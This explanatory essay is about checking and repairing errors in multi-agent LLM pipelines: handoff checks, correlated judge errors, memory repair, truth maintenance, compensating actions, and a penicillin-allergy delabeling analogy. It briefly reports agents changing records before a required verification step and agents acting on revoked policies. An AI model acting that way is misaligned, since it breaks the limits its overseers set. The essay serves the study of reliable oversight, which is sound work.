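Singh and Pawar directly tested which handoff to check. Their earlier experiment had shown that altered figures become harder to detect downstream. In this one, they ran three versions of the four-agent pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash, again altering 346 figures after the first step. A program compared the numbers with reference answers, allowing a 2% difference.

| Measure | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
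|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no surviving altered figure | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Rated internal consistency (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar's experiment can't support their conclusion that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The handoff checks sent corrections to the next agent, but the end check ran after the last agent had finished and could not change the report. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of checking early with the effect of being able to make repairs, and the 2.3-point gain from the end check can only be variation between runs.

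A fairer test would let the end check send the report back for correction. This might well have fixed many errors, since a similar program in the earlier experiment still recognised 67.1% of the altered figures in the final text.

The reported drop in quality has the same problem. Singh and Pawar describe a drop from 4.44 to 3.93, but the version with the end check is in effect a second run with no checks. Compared with the other unchecked version, the drop is 0.23, smaller than the 0.28 difference between the two unchecked versions.

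The checks also had unusually good evidence. In the earlier experiment, the program's reference answers included the benchmark's correct answers, supporting passages from the filings, and the first agent's unaltered output. For the handoff checks, Singh and Pawar mention a looser tolerance but no change of reference, so the program probably had the original figures there too. A real pipeline has no clean copy of the first agent's output to check against, so a checker would have to find the right cell in the filing, which the ferry company's extracting agent failed to do. The detection rates are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a builder should expect.

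The three handoff checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the altered figures, so they missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. Singh and Pawar multiply these miss rates to predict that all three checks would miss 10.6% of the errors, but they actually missed 23.1%. Multiplying assumes that the checks miss errors independently, and these mostly missed the same ones. The first caught 261 of the 346 altered figures and all three together caught 266, so the later two caught only five of the 85 that the first missed. All three used the same program, so if it can't match a figure at one handoff because of the way the figure is written, it may fail again at the next.

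The 89.3% escape rate at the last handoff also overstates how often the check failed, because only 24.6% of the altered figures were still in the text by then. Singh and Pawar take the rate to mean that errors in finished prose are nearly impossible to recover, but the three checks caught roughly 78%, 74% and 43% of the altered figures still present. Detection still gets worse once the figures are in prose, but much less steeply than the escape rates suggest.

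The first check caught nearly all the errors that were detected, while they were still plain figures. The second check mostly flagged the same errors again, because 70.2% of the altered figures were still in the second agent's output. The repeated flags may have helped to get those figures removed.

### Every handoff or only before irreversible actions

In the earlier example, 10 of the 1,000 claims are still wrong after the first check. If a second check had the same accuracy and its mistakes were unrelated to the first check's, it would catch eight of them and raise about 20 more false alarms. If the two checks' missed errors overlapped as much as in Singh and Pawar's pipeline, the second check would probably catch one or none and raise just as many false alarms.

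Checking at every handoff is therefore most useful if each check tests what the previous agent added. After the calculating agent finishes, a program can recompute the growth rate. The writing agent then adds the claim that an ageing fleet caused the increase, and a checker can look for the document that supports it. REPA, the method for predicting how injected errors spread, could help choose which agent to give extra evidence.

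Irreversible actions, such as payments, need a check even if earlier steps had their own, because there is no later chance to catch the error. There are usually far fewer of these actions than claims, so false alarms cause less disruption overall. The check can also be limited to the claims that the action depends on. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that analysing a log after the task ends is useful for auditing but can't prevent harm during the task. Checking the whole plan in advance can prevent harm, but only if the agent has a complete plan by then.

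A check should be able to block the tool call itself. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to complete a verification step before changing any records. When the agent was left to follow this rule on its own, it made 4.3% of its changes too early. When software blocked changes until verification was complete, none of 467 changes came too early, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before (49.0% versus 46.2%). With another design, which divided the work into phases and limited the actions allowed in each, the agent made 4.4% of its changes too early and completed only 20.0% of tasks.

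Someone also has to decide which actions count as irreversible. *POLAR* (2026) uses a hand-written catalogue of tools and how to undo their effects, and blocks a call if the catalogue lists no acceptable way to undo it. This improved average results for four of six airline-booking agents. A mistake in the catalogue would let a dangerous call through, but a person can read and correct the catalogue.

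*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) argues for a broader rule. Its software checks every action that changes something on the screen, including reversible ones, because there may be no later component that could undo a mistake. This is a good reason not to check only payments and deletions. An agent can overwrite a note in shared memory at any time, but if no step rereads old notes, a false one is permanent in practice. Singh and Pawar also recommend a check before any write to lasting memory, although they didn't test one.

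### What different checkers can catch

| Checker | In the ferry pipeline | What it catches well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic matching | A program compares "£5.2m" with the cell that the record cites | Altered or miscopied values | A real value from the wrong column |
| Tests | A program recalculates the growth rate | Wrong arithmetic, code that doesn't run | Wrong inputs, cases that no test covers |
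| Re-querying the source | A program or an agent looks up 2024 spending again | Misread and outdated values | Errors in the source or in a shared text conversion |
| Independent model | Another model compares the briefing with the report | Changed meanings, unsupported explanations | Mistakes that both models make |
| Human review | An accountant reads the briefing next to the report | Errors that depend on knowledge outside the documents | Whatever the reviewer lacks the time or evidence to check |

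Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, call a check written as ordinary program logic a *gate* and a model that answers one specific question a *judge*. A gate costs almost nothing to run and returns the same result every time, but it passes any error that its rule doesn't describe. *Maat* (2026), which applies fixed rules to the handoffs between agents, has the same limit. In Afoud and Wu's pilot, gates made eight of the nine corrections, though 47 runs of one small model are weak evidence of the proportion elsewhere. Running the gates first and giving a judge only what they pass still makes sense because it saves money.

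Human review is the slowest of the five. A person who spent ten minutes on each of the 59 flags in the earlier example would need nearly ten hours to confirm 40 errors. If they also had to review about 28 flags from a second, unrelated check, of which only eight were real errors, they might well stop reading them closely. It makes more sense to reserve human review for decisions where an error would do serious harm. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes human approval by default for every irreversible call, except those declared in advance in a verified set of agent instructions.

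### Checks written for each subtask

Fixed rules work for a pipeline that does the same job every day, but an agent that plans each task afresh needs new checks each time. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025) have the planning model write them. Their system, VERIMAP, divides a task into subtasks, names the output that each must produce, and writes its pass criteria as short Python tests or as instructions for a model judge. If an output fails any check, the agent tries again with the error message, up to three times. If it still fails, the planner writes a new plan, up to five times.

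One experiment compared VERIMAP with a similar system whose general judge received only the subtask's instruction and context but could use the same tools. GPT-4.1 did the planning, and the smaller GPT-4o mini carried out the subtasks.

| Test set | Accuracy: general judge | Accuracy: VERIMAP | Wrong but passed: general judge | Wrong but passed: VERIMAP | Right but failed: general judge | Right but failed: VERIMAP |
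|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news articles) | 77.6% | 78.2% | 18.8% | 21.2% | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 89.0% | 93.9% | 13.5% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 18.6% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | 28.4% | 40.5% | 71.6% | 23.0% | 0.0% | 21.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.0% | 93.6% | 12.8% | 6.4% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 29.0% | 41.2% | 65.4% | 55.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% |

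The last four columns seem to be shares of all tasks. If so, the general judge approved everything on the hard programming set, since it passed wrong answers on 71.6% of tasks and right answers on the other 28.4%. VERIMAP's tests rejected most of the wrong programs there, but also about half of the right ones.

On the competition problems, VERIMAP's checks passed nearly all of the wrong final answers. This is partly because VERIMAP retries answers that fail, so the wrong answers left at the end are mostly ones that passed. But more than half of the answers that passed every check were wrong, so "passed" would be a very misleading verification status.

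One of those problems shows how the choice of evidence can matter. It asked for a value of *x* that never solves

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

whatever the value of *a*. Both systems rearranged the equation to give *a* as a fraction, saw that the denominator is zero when *x* is 2 or −2, and concluded that both values qualify. However, the numerator is also zero at −2, so −2 solves the equation for every *a*, and only 2 is right. The general judge saw just the step that produced the two values, and approved them. VERIMAP's plan also carried the expression from the first step forward to the final one, where a Python test caught the mistake.

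VERIMAP's advantage is largest where a program can run the checks. On the news questions, nearly all its checks were instructions for a model judge, and it was barely more accurate than the general judge. It was 10 points less accurate when o3 did the planning instead, and 14 points less accurate with Claude Sonnet 4. All these models are old, but even with newer ones, a judgement about a news article will be harder to test than a program.

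The planner writes both the instructions and the checks, so a misunderstanding can end up in both. If the planner asked the extracting agent for "the 2024 figure in the maintenance row" and tested for exactly that, £5.2 million would pass.

### Why checking a summary adds little

Like the reviewing agent in the ferry pipeline, a checker that sees only an agent's summary can judge only what that agent included.

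In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) measured how hiding detail in an agent's log affects a model's verdict on it. They gave seven models logs of agents at work and asked for a verdict, such as whether a step was correct or a run was safe. They then hid some of the detail in the logs, asked the same models again, and counted how many correct verdicts turned into a wrong verdict or none.

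| What the checker no longer saw | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|
| The individual operations inside a combined action | 31.0% |
| The work of an agent that had received part of the task | 30.9% |
| The earlier history, replaced by a short marker | 20.3% |

These figures overstate the loss in accuracy, because they leave out verdicts that changed from wrong to right. Some of the models also did little better than guessing on the full logs of one test set, and a verdict that is right by chance easily changes to a wrong one.

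The repair tests provide better evidence that the missing detail was the cause. In a smaller experiment with two models, asking again with the same shortened log recovered 23% to 33% of the lost verdicts, which roughly indicates how many were lost only because verdicts vary between runs. Adding back the sequence of actions and tools, without their contents, recovered 34% to 54%. Restoring the exact original material recovered 74% to 83%. Letting the checker read the original log is therefore much more useful than repeating the check on the shortened one.

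The checker's instructions affect whether missing information leads to wrong verdicts or withheld ones. When the individual operations were hidden, 15.8% of a plain judge's correct verdicts became wrong, and it almost never withheld a verdict. For a judge that had to identify its evidence and decide whether it was sufficient, 10.6% became wrong and another 24.0% were withheld. The second judge is an improvement only if the pipeline treats a withheld verdict as a failed check, and it is worse if the pipeline treats one as approval.

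### Whether a different model is a more independent checker

Using another company's model as the checker reduces shared mistakes less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies.

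Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. If two independent judges were each wrong 8% of the time, both would be wrong in 0.6% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong in about 5% of cases, so the second judge repeats roughly 60% of the first one's errors. A majority vote of all three was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one judge.

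Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If three strong judges all disagree with a label, the label could be wrong. With error rates this low, a few bad labels would noticeably raise the correlation.

Adding weaker models made the group more independent but not reliably more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, and the mixed group provided as much independent information as about four independent judges, up from two. On the same 400 cases, its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. On a second set of cases, the mixed group did better than those three, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

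*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is more positive about changing models. Across nine sets of problems, models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from a different model family. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. The models tested were older and had at most 72 billion parameters. The two studies are compatible, since a checker from a different family can be better than the same model and still share many of its errors. A builder can test a particular checker with a method from *Verification Mirage* (2026), by showing it only wrong answers, hiding which model wrote them, and seeing whether it accepts its own more often.

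The choice of evidence probably matters more than the choice of model. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used the same model as worker and checker on professional tasks such as financial reports and spreadsheets, with ten attempts at each task. On one of the five test sets, values that all ten Claude Opus 4.8 attempts agreed on were still wrong 34% of the time, so agreement between runs was weak evidence that a value was correct.

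Their checker could open the source files and recalculate figures. One part investigated values the attempts disagreed on, and another looked for evidence against values they agreed on. The table gives Opus 4.8's average scores across the five test sets.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no check | 49.6 |
| A judge reads the ten attempts and picks the best | 50.6 |
| A checker with the source files picks the best | 51.6 |
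| The same, with the two-part procedure and written checking guidance | 53.7 |
| The full method, which also corrects the chosen attempt | 56.1 |

About half of the gain from better selection came from access to the files, and the rest came from the procedure and guidance. The checker was much better at settling disagreements than at finding shared errors. Its choice scored 6.1 points above the average attempt in tasks where the answers differed, but only 0.6 points above it in tasks where all ten attempts gave the same answer.

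In about 70% of the shared errors that the checker missed, it had confirmed a correct intermediate result, and the mistake was in a later step. Checking the ferry company's two figures would likewise not catch a growth rate that the next agent calculates wrongly. When Zhang and colleagues let the model write its own checking guidance from past failures, it added a warning not to treat a matching recalculation as confirmation.

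None of these studies compares a checker that uses a different model but can't see the source with one that uses the same model and can. But the inspecting agents in Bu and colleagues' arithmetic pipelines were far more useful when they could see the original problem, and in the study of 95 failed runs, the judge that would have reached the most errors read evidence the working agent hadn't used. A builder who can make only one improvement should probably give the checker the source documents rather than switch it to another company's model.

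### What happens when a check fails

A failed check has to change what the pipeline does. In Afoud and Wu's design, the working agent can't overrule a check's verdict. The controlling program allows a fixed number of retries, then returns the name of the level that failed instead of an answer. In their pilot, agents without checks answered none of ten questions and ran until they hit a limit. With checks and no planning step, they answered eight and declined the other two. The pilot didn't separately test the controls that stop an agent repeating itself, so those may explain part of the improvement.

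A correction should contain the right value. Singh and Pawar's checks added a note to the text and relied on the next agent to use the corrected figure. In 87 of the 266 cases the checks caught (32.7%), the false figure disappeared but the correct one never replaced it. If the checker has the correct figure, ordinary software can insert it. If it can detect only that something is wrong, the claim's status field should record that, and any irreversible action that depends on the claim should wait.

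Retrying until an answer passes a check doesn't make a passing answer more likely to be right. Suppose an agent is right 40% of the time, and its check passes 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, 36 right answers and 30 wrong ones pass, so a passing answer is right about 55% of the time. If each retry is a fresh attempt at the same odds, allowing ten tries instead of two produces more passing answers but leaves that figure unchanged. Raising it requires a better agent or a better check.

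False alarms can also lead to new errors during repair. Of the 59 flagged claims in the earlier example, 19 are true. If a model rewrote every flagged claim from memory, it could make up to 19 true claims false, nearly twice as many as the 10 errors that the check missed. A repair step should therefore change a claim only if it can cite evidence for the new value, and otherwise leave the claim flagged.

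## Removing an error after it has spread

Suppose someone discovers that the ferry company's figure was wrong a week after the briefing went out. Replacing £5.2 million with £4.2 million in the first agent's output does not correct anything already produced from it. The 30% rise and the ageing fleet are still in the draft, the pipeline's memory may hold a note that the company has a cost problem, and the client still has the email.

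In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the harm done by outdated conclusions left in an agent's memory. Their agent answered questions about fictional supply chains and stored its conclusions, and the researchers later corrected some of the underlying facts. When memory held both the corrected fact and the outdated conclusion, the agent answered 90.7% of 462 later questions correctly. Removing the outdated conclusion raised this to 99.6%. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1%, so the harm came from the outdated conclusion's content.

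The damage was greater on questions that took several lookups. In 38 cases where a new fact had made a stored intermediate answer wrong, keeping that answer cut GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy to 55.3%, compared with 92.1% when it stored no intermediate answers.

### A repair procedure

1. *Stop new uses.* Block the false claim, and pause any step that is about to use it or anything known to rest on it.
2. *Find everything that depends on it.* Follow the provenance records forward to calculations, drafts, memory notes, messages and payments.
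3. *Withdraw what has lost its support.* Take these items out of use, but keep them where an investigator can read them.
4. *Recompute what still matters.* The growth rate needs a new value. A discarded draft doesn't.
5. *Compensate for outside effects.* Send the client a correction.
6. *Confirm that the claim doesn't return.* Run the original request again on the repaired memory, and search for the claim after the next routine update.

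The system in *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) carries out the first four steps. It withdraws every affected item, builds replacements, tests them, and uses a replacement only if the items it relies on are also sound. Skipping the initial withdrawal cut repair time by about half, but left every affected item in use during the repair.

Tests on replacements need to examine content, because checking only the format had a false-pass rate of 88.6%. Withdrawn items also can't always be restored. After corrections to tool-use records, the system could restore only 45.1% of the items it tried to rebuild, and repairing everything possible would have restored 48.8%.

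### Truth maintenance

Deciding what to withdraw is an old problem in AI. In *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), Jon Doyle described a program that records the reasons for another program's beliefs so that it can revise them when an assumption turns out to be false. As Shapiro explains in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (1998), each belief has one or more *justifications*, and each justification lists the beliefs it needs. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications holds and "out" otherwise. To retract a belief, the system marks it "out", then works forward through the beliefs that depend on it, marking "out" any that have no working justification left.

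Here are five beliefs that the ferry pipeline might hold, treating the 2023 figure as settled.

| Belief | Justification | After withdrawing A |
|---|---|---|
| A. Maintenance cost £5.2m in 2024 | The extracting agent's reading of the annual report | Out |
| B. Two ferries need new engines | A safety inspection | In |
| C. Maintenance costs rose 30% in 2024 | A | Out |
| D. At the same growth rate, maintenance will cost £6.8m in 2025 | A and C together | Out |
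| E. The company faces large repair bills in 2025 | C alone, or B alone | In |

Withdrawing A removes the only justification for C, and D is removed too because it needs both A and C. E loses the justification that depends on C, but the system keeps E because the inspection still supports it. If the inspection later turns out to concern another company's ferries, withdrawing B removes E as well. The correct figure of £4.2 million is added as a new belief, which the pipeline can use to calculate a 5% rise and a forecast of about £4.4 million.

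E should survive only if its second justification is independent of A. If B came from a news article that quoted the briefing, it would rest on A too. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) proposes a design that makes this easier to see by labeling each belief with the sets of starting assumptions under which it holds. E's label would be "A, or B". If B rested on A, the label would be only "A", and withdrawing A would remove E at once.

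These systems also record combinations of assumptions that led to a contradiction, so that the program doesn't try them again, but they can't identify which assumption is wrong. Shapiro describes one system that just showed the user all the assumptions that could be wrong.

### Why free text makes this hard

Doyle's program relies on the reasoning program to report each conclusion together with its justifications, but a paragraph written by a language model doesn't show which statements depended on which. A sentence may also need rewriting even when its conclusion survives. For example, the briefing might express E as "The company faces large repair bills after last year's 30% jump," which would have to be reworded because it mentions the jump, even though E still holds.

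A repair program that has only rough links can only estimate whether an item still has enough support. The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps an item if a single unaffected source supports any part of it. It would keep a travel plan that sets a destination and a budget even if the remaining source covers only the destination. In the paper's main test, 141 of 143 memories derived from faulty material passed this check, and the method withdrew none of them. Doyle's rule is stricter, because a justification fails if any belief it needs is missing.

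A single missing link can also hide every affected item beyond it. When Zhao and colleagues deleted 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use.

Chae and colleagues got a more encouraging result by asking a language model to link each conclusion only to the memories that materially supported it. In the longest chains of reasoning, following these links reached only about half of the conclusions that had depended on a corrected fact, but at least 95% of those that were wrong. Following the same number of randomly chosen links reached about two-thirds of the wrong conclusions.

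The two results differ partly because they count different things. Zhao and colleagues count everything derived from the changed source, while Chae and colleagues found that only about a quarter of such conclusions were wrong after a correction. Zhao and colleagues also found that six existing memory systems left 70–94% of affected items in service, but for the same reason, this probably overstates how much false information remained.

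The links the model recorded worked because they nearly always included enough support to guarantee the conclusion. In the ferry example, recording only B as the reason for E would be enough. If A were withdrawn, E would rightly stay, and if B were withdrawn, the agent would reconsider E using everything it knows. But Chae and colleagues tested yes-or-no conclusions drawn by fixed rules and left narrative summaries to future work. Asking a reasoning model to record the links used about 100,000 tokens per test episode and saved only about 2,500 tokens of repair work.

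### Whether agents revise what they have stored

Language models often drop a conclusion when they lose one reason for it, even if another reason remains. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. All the models chose correctly at first. The researchers then withdrew the priority. The models switched correctly 93.1% of the time when another candidate had the highest score, but kept the right answer only 46.7% of the time when the original candidate had the highest score.

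Brief written reasoning raised the figure from 46.7% to 74.5%. Instructions to review the remaining evidence helped much less, adding an average of 3.2 points across four sets of problems. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so larger models may not share the bias. On one of the four sets, the models did worse when the answer had to change.

The opposite failure is to keep a belief that a later fact has implicitly ruled out. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios of this kind. For example, a user says they cycle to work, mentions months later that they have broken a leg, and then asks for a commuting plan without ever saying they no longer cycle. The best model tested answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

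Even an explicit correction may not last. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose memory gave the wrong room as the agent's location and listed an unknown substance in an empty pot. After the agent saw the kitchen and the empty pot, the update fixed the location but kept the substance, and the location later became wrong again. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a model can also retrieve the correction and still answer with the old fact.

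Memory software can cause this problem by returning both the old and new versions. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, stored revoked policies and their replacements in five memory products. One revoked policy, for example, let a single reviewer approve a software release. Two products always ranked the revoked policy above its replacement, although one did so only with a non-default setting. In 43.1% of 1,620 trials, agents then took the action that the revoked policy allowed. The agents received the text of both policies without dates or revocation marks, so they had no reliable way to tell which was current.

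Telling the agents to disregard superseded policies lowered the rate only to 37.2%. Having the software withhold revoked records lowered it to zero, but this works only if the software has recorded the revocation. When the researchers supplied the change as ordinary prose, three of the five products recorded the revocation in none of the nine scenarios, and the other two recorded it in four and six.

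Withholding the wrong record can be worse than withholding nothing. An early version of Shen and colleagues' filter treated the order of search results as a sign of age. With one product, it hid the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) finds that losing a current fact does substantially more damage than keeping an outdated one. If a repair program can't determine which of two records is newer, it should keep both and flag the conflict.

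Wang, Yu and colleagues also tested whether repairs last. They created 150 failed tasks in shopping, travel and customer support, and told each repair method which memories were faulty. After a successful repair, they ran the user's last request again on the repaired memory. The fourth column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Repair method | Answer fixed | Fixed answers that failed again | Fixed and stayed fixed | Model calls |
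|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 4.1 |
| Let a model judge what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Follow recorded links and rerun only what the answer needs | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| The same, but rerun nearly all the steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

Following the links and rerunning selected steps fixed the most answers at first, but the broad rerun fixed the most for good, at about four times the cost. The selective method's repeat failures mostly occurred where an outdated record had survived a failed update or deletion. All the methods used GPT-4o, and each ran only once, so the ranking is more useful than the exact rates.

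### Saved states and compensating actions

Restoring a saved state returns an agent's memory, plan and files to an earlier point. This removes a false claim if the agent saved the state before the claim arose, but also removes all the good work done since. Restoring a saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs in the study.

Restoring the state can't reach anything outside it.

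| Effect of the error | After restoring the agent's saved state | What else to do |
|---|---|---|
| A note in the agent's own memory | Gone, along with later correct notes | Redo the correct work |
| A copy in another agent's memory | Still there | Trace and withdraw the copy |
| An email to a client | Still in the client's inbox | Send a correction |
| A payment | Still made, but the agent may have no record of it | Request a refund, and block a second payment |

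The case in the last row is the most dangerous, because an agent that has lost its record of a payment may pay again. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a common safeguard, which is to give each request a permanent identifier and keep a lasting record of completed requests, so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat. This record has to be stored separately from the saved state, or restoring the state would erase it too.

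Software can use *compensating actions* to counteract effects that it can't erase. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces the idea to sagas, a database technique that divides a long transaction into small ones and pairs each with an operation that undoes its effects. Suppose an agent books a flight, books a hotel and charges the customer, all for the wrong date. The compensating actions are to refund the customer, cancel the hotel and cancel the flight, usually in that order. *SagaLLM* (2025) saves each step's inputs and outputs so another program can compensate for the step much later, even if the original agent is no longer available.

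A compensating action rarely restores the exact original state. The airline may keep a fee, and correcting the ferry briefing won't reverse a share sale that a client has already made because of it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore sorts actions in advance by whether software can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. A refund is also a new outside action, and an agent that has misdiagnosed the error could refund a correct charge. Agent libOS treats compensation as a separate operation that needs its own authorisation.

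Few agent systems offer any of this. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It recommends linking every external effect, such as an email or payment, to the records that justified it, so that when a record turns out to be wrong, the operator knows which effects to deal with.

### Penicillin allergy labels

Allergy labels are one of the few parts of a medical record where removing false entries is an established practice. According to *Penicillin Allergy Delabeling* (Shah, Sheraz and Ali, 2023), about 15% of hospital patients report a penicillin allergy, but over 90% of them are not allergic. The label is associated with longer hospital stays and more deaths in hospital.

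*Outpatient penicillin allergy de-labeling in primary care* describes how staff at two clinics messaged 1,284 patients to try to remove their allergy labels. Of the 87 who completed testing, 84 (96.6%) tested negative for the allergy. These patients had chosen to be tested and had unknown or mostly mild-sounding histories, so the figure may not apply to everyone with the label. Only 110 of the 1,284 patients (8.6%) lost their label. Some of them had tested negative elsewhere long before, but nobody had updated the record.

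Clinicians can sometimes remove a penicillin allergy label just by reviewing the patient's history, for example if the record names the wrong antibiotic. Otherwise, they can give the patient a supervised dose of a penicillin such as amoxicillin, known as an oral challenge. In *Rising to the Challenge*, staff at a US veterans' hospital interviewed 154 inpatients and removed 53 labels: 26 based on history alone, 23 after an oral challenge and 4 after referral to an allergist. None of the challenges caused a reaction.

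Published accounts differ on how often removed labels come back. The veterans' hospital found one inappropriate return among its 53 patients (2%). Monday, Goteti and colleagues (2022), in *Penicillin allergy reinstatement in a cohort of patients previously delabeled*, describe returns as frequent but say there is little data on how and why they happen. Shah and colleagues also report that a significant number of patients regain the label at later hospital visits.

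When a hospital removes a patient's penicillin allergy label, the patient's other doctors may never learn of it. *Penicillin allergy delabeling in a German University Hospital* describes a project that removed the label from 54 patients. Of these, 33 agreed to a follow-up with their family doctor after eight months, and 13 of the doctors returned a questionnaire. Ten of the 13 had "no penicillin allergy" on file, but nine of those ten had not known about the allergy, so they may never have had a label to remove. Only three of the 13 said that the hospital's discharge letter mentioned the removal. The hospital's files suggest that most of the others never received the letter or didn't read it.

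Old evidence of an allergy can also survive within a single hospital's records. *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* explains that notes and laboratory results often contain allergy information that isn't linked to the official allergy list. If a clinician deletes the list entry, the old notes remain, and a later reader could add the allergy again. The clinician can warn that reader by replacing the entry with one such as "penicillin allergy ruled out by oral challenge, May 2026". An agent's memory could likewise keep the refutation and its evidence while excluding the false claim from ordinary searches.

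Such an entry should not block new evidence. In *PEN-DEL*, a hospital project that removed the label from 24 older patients, one patient developed an extensive itchy rash about a week after the challenge. The team restored the label and added details of the reaction.
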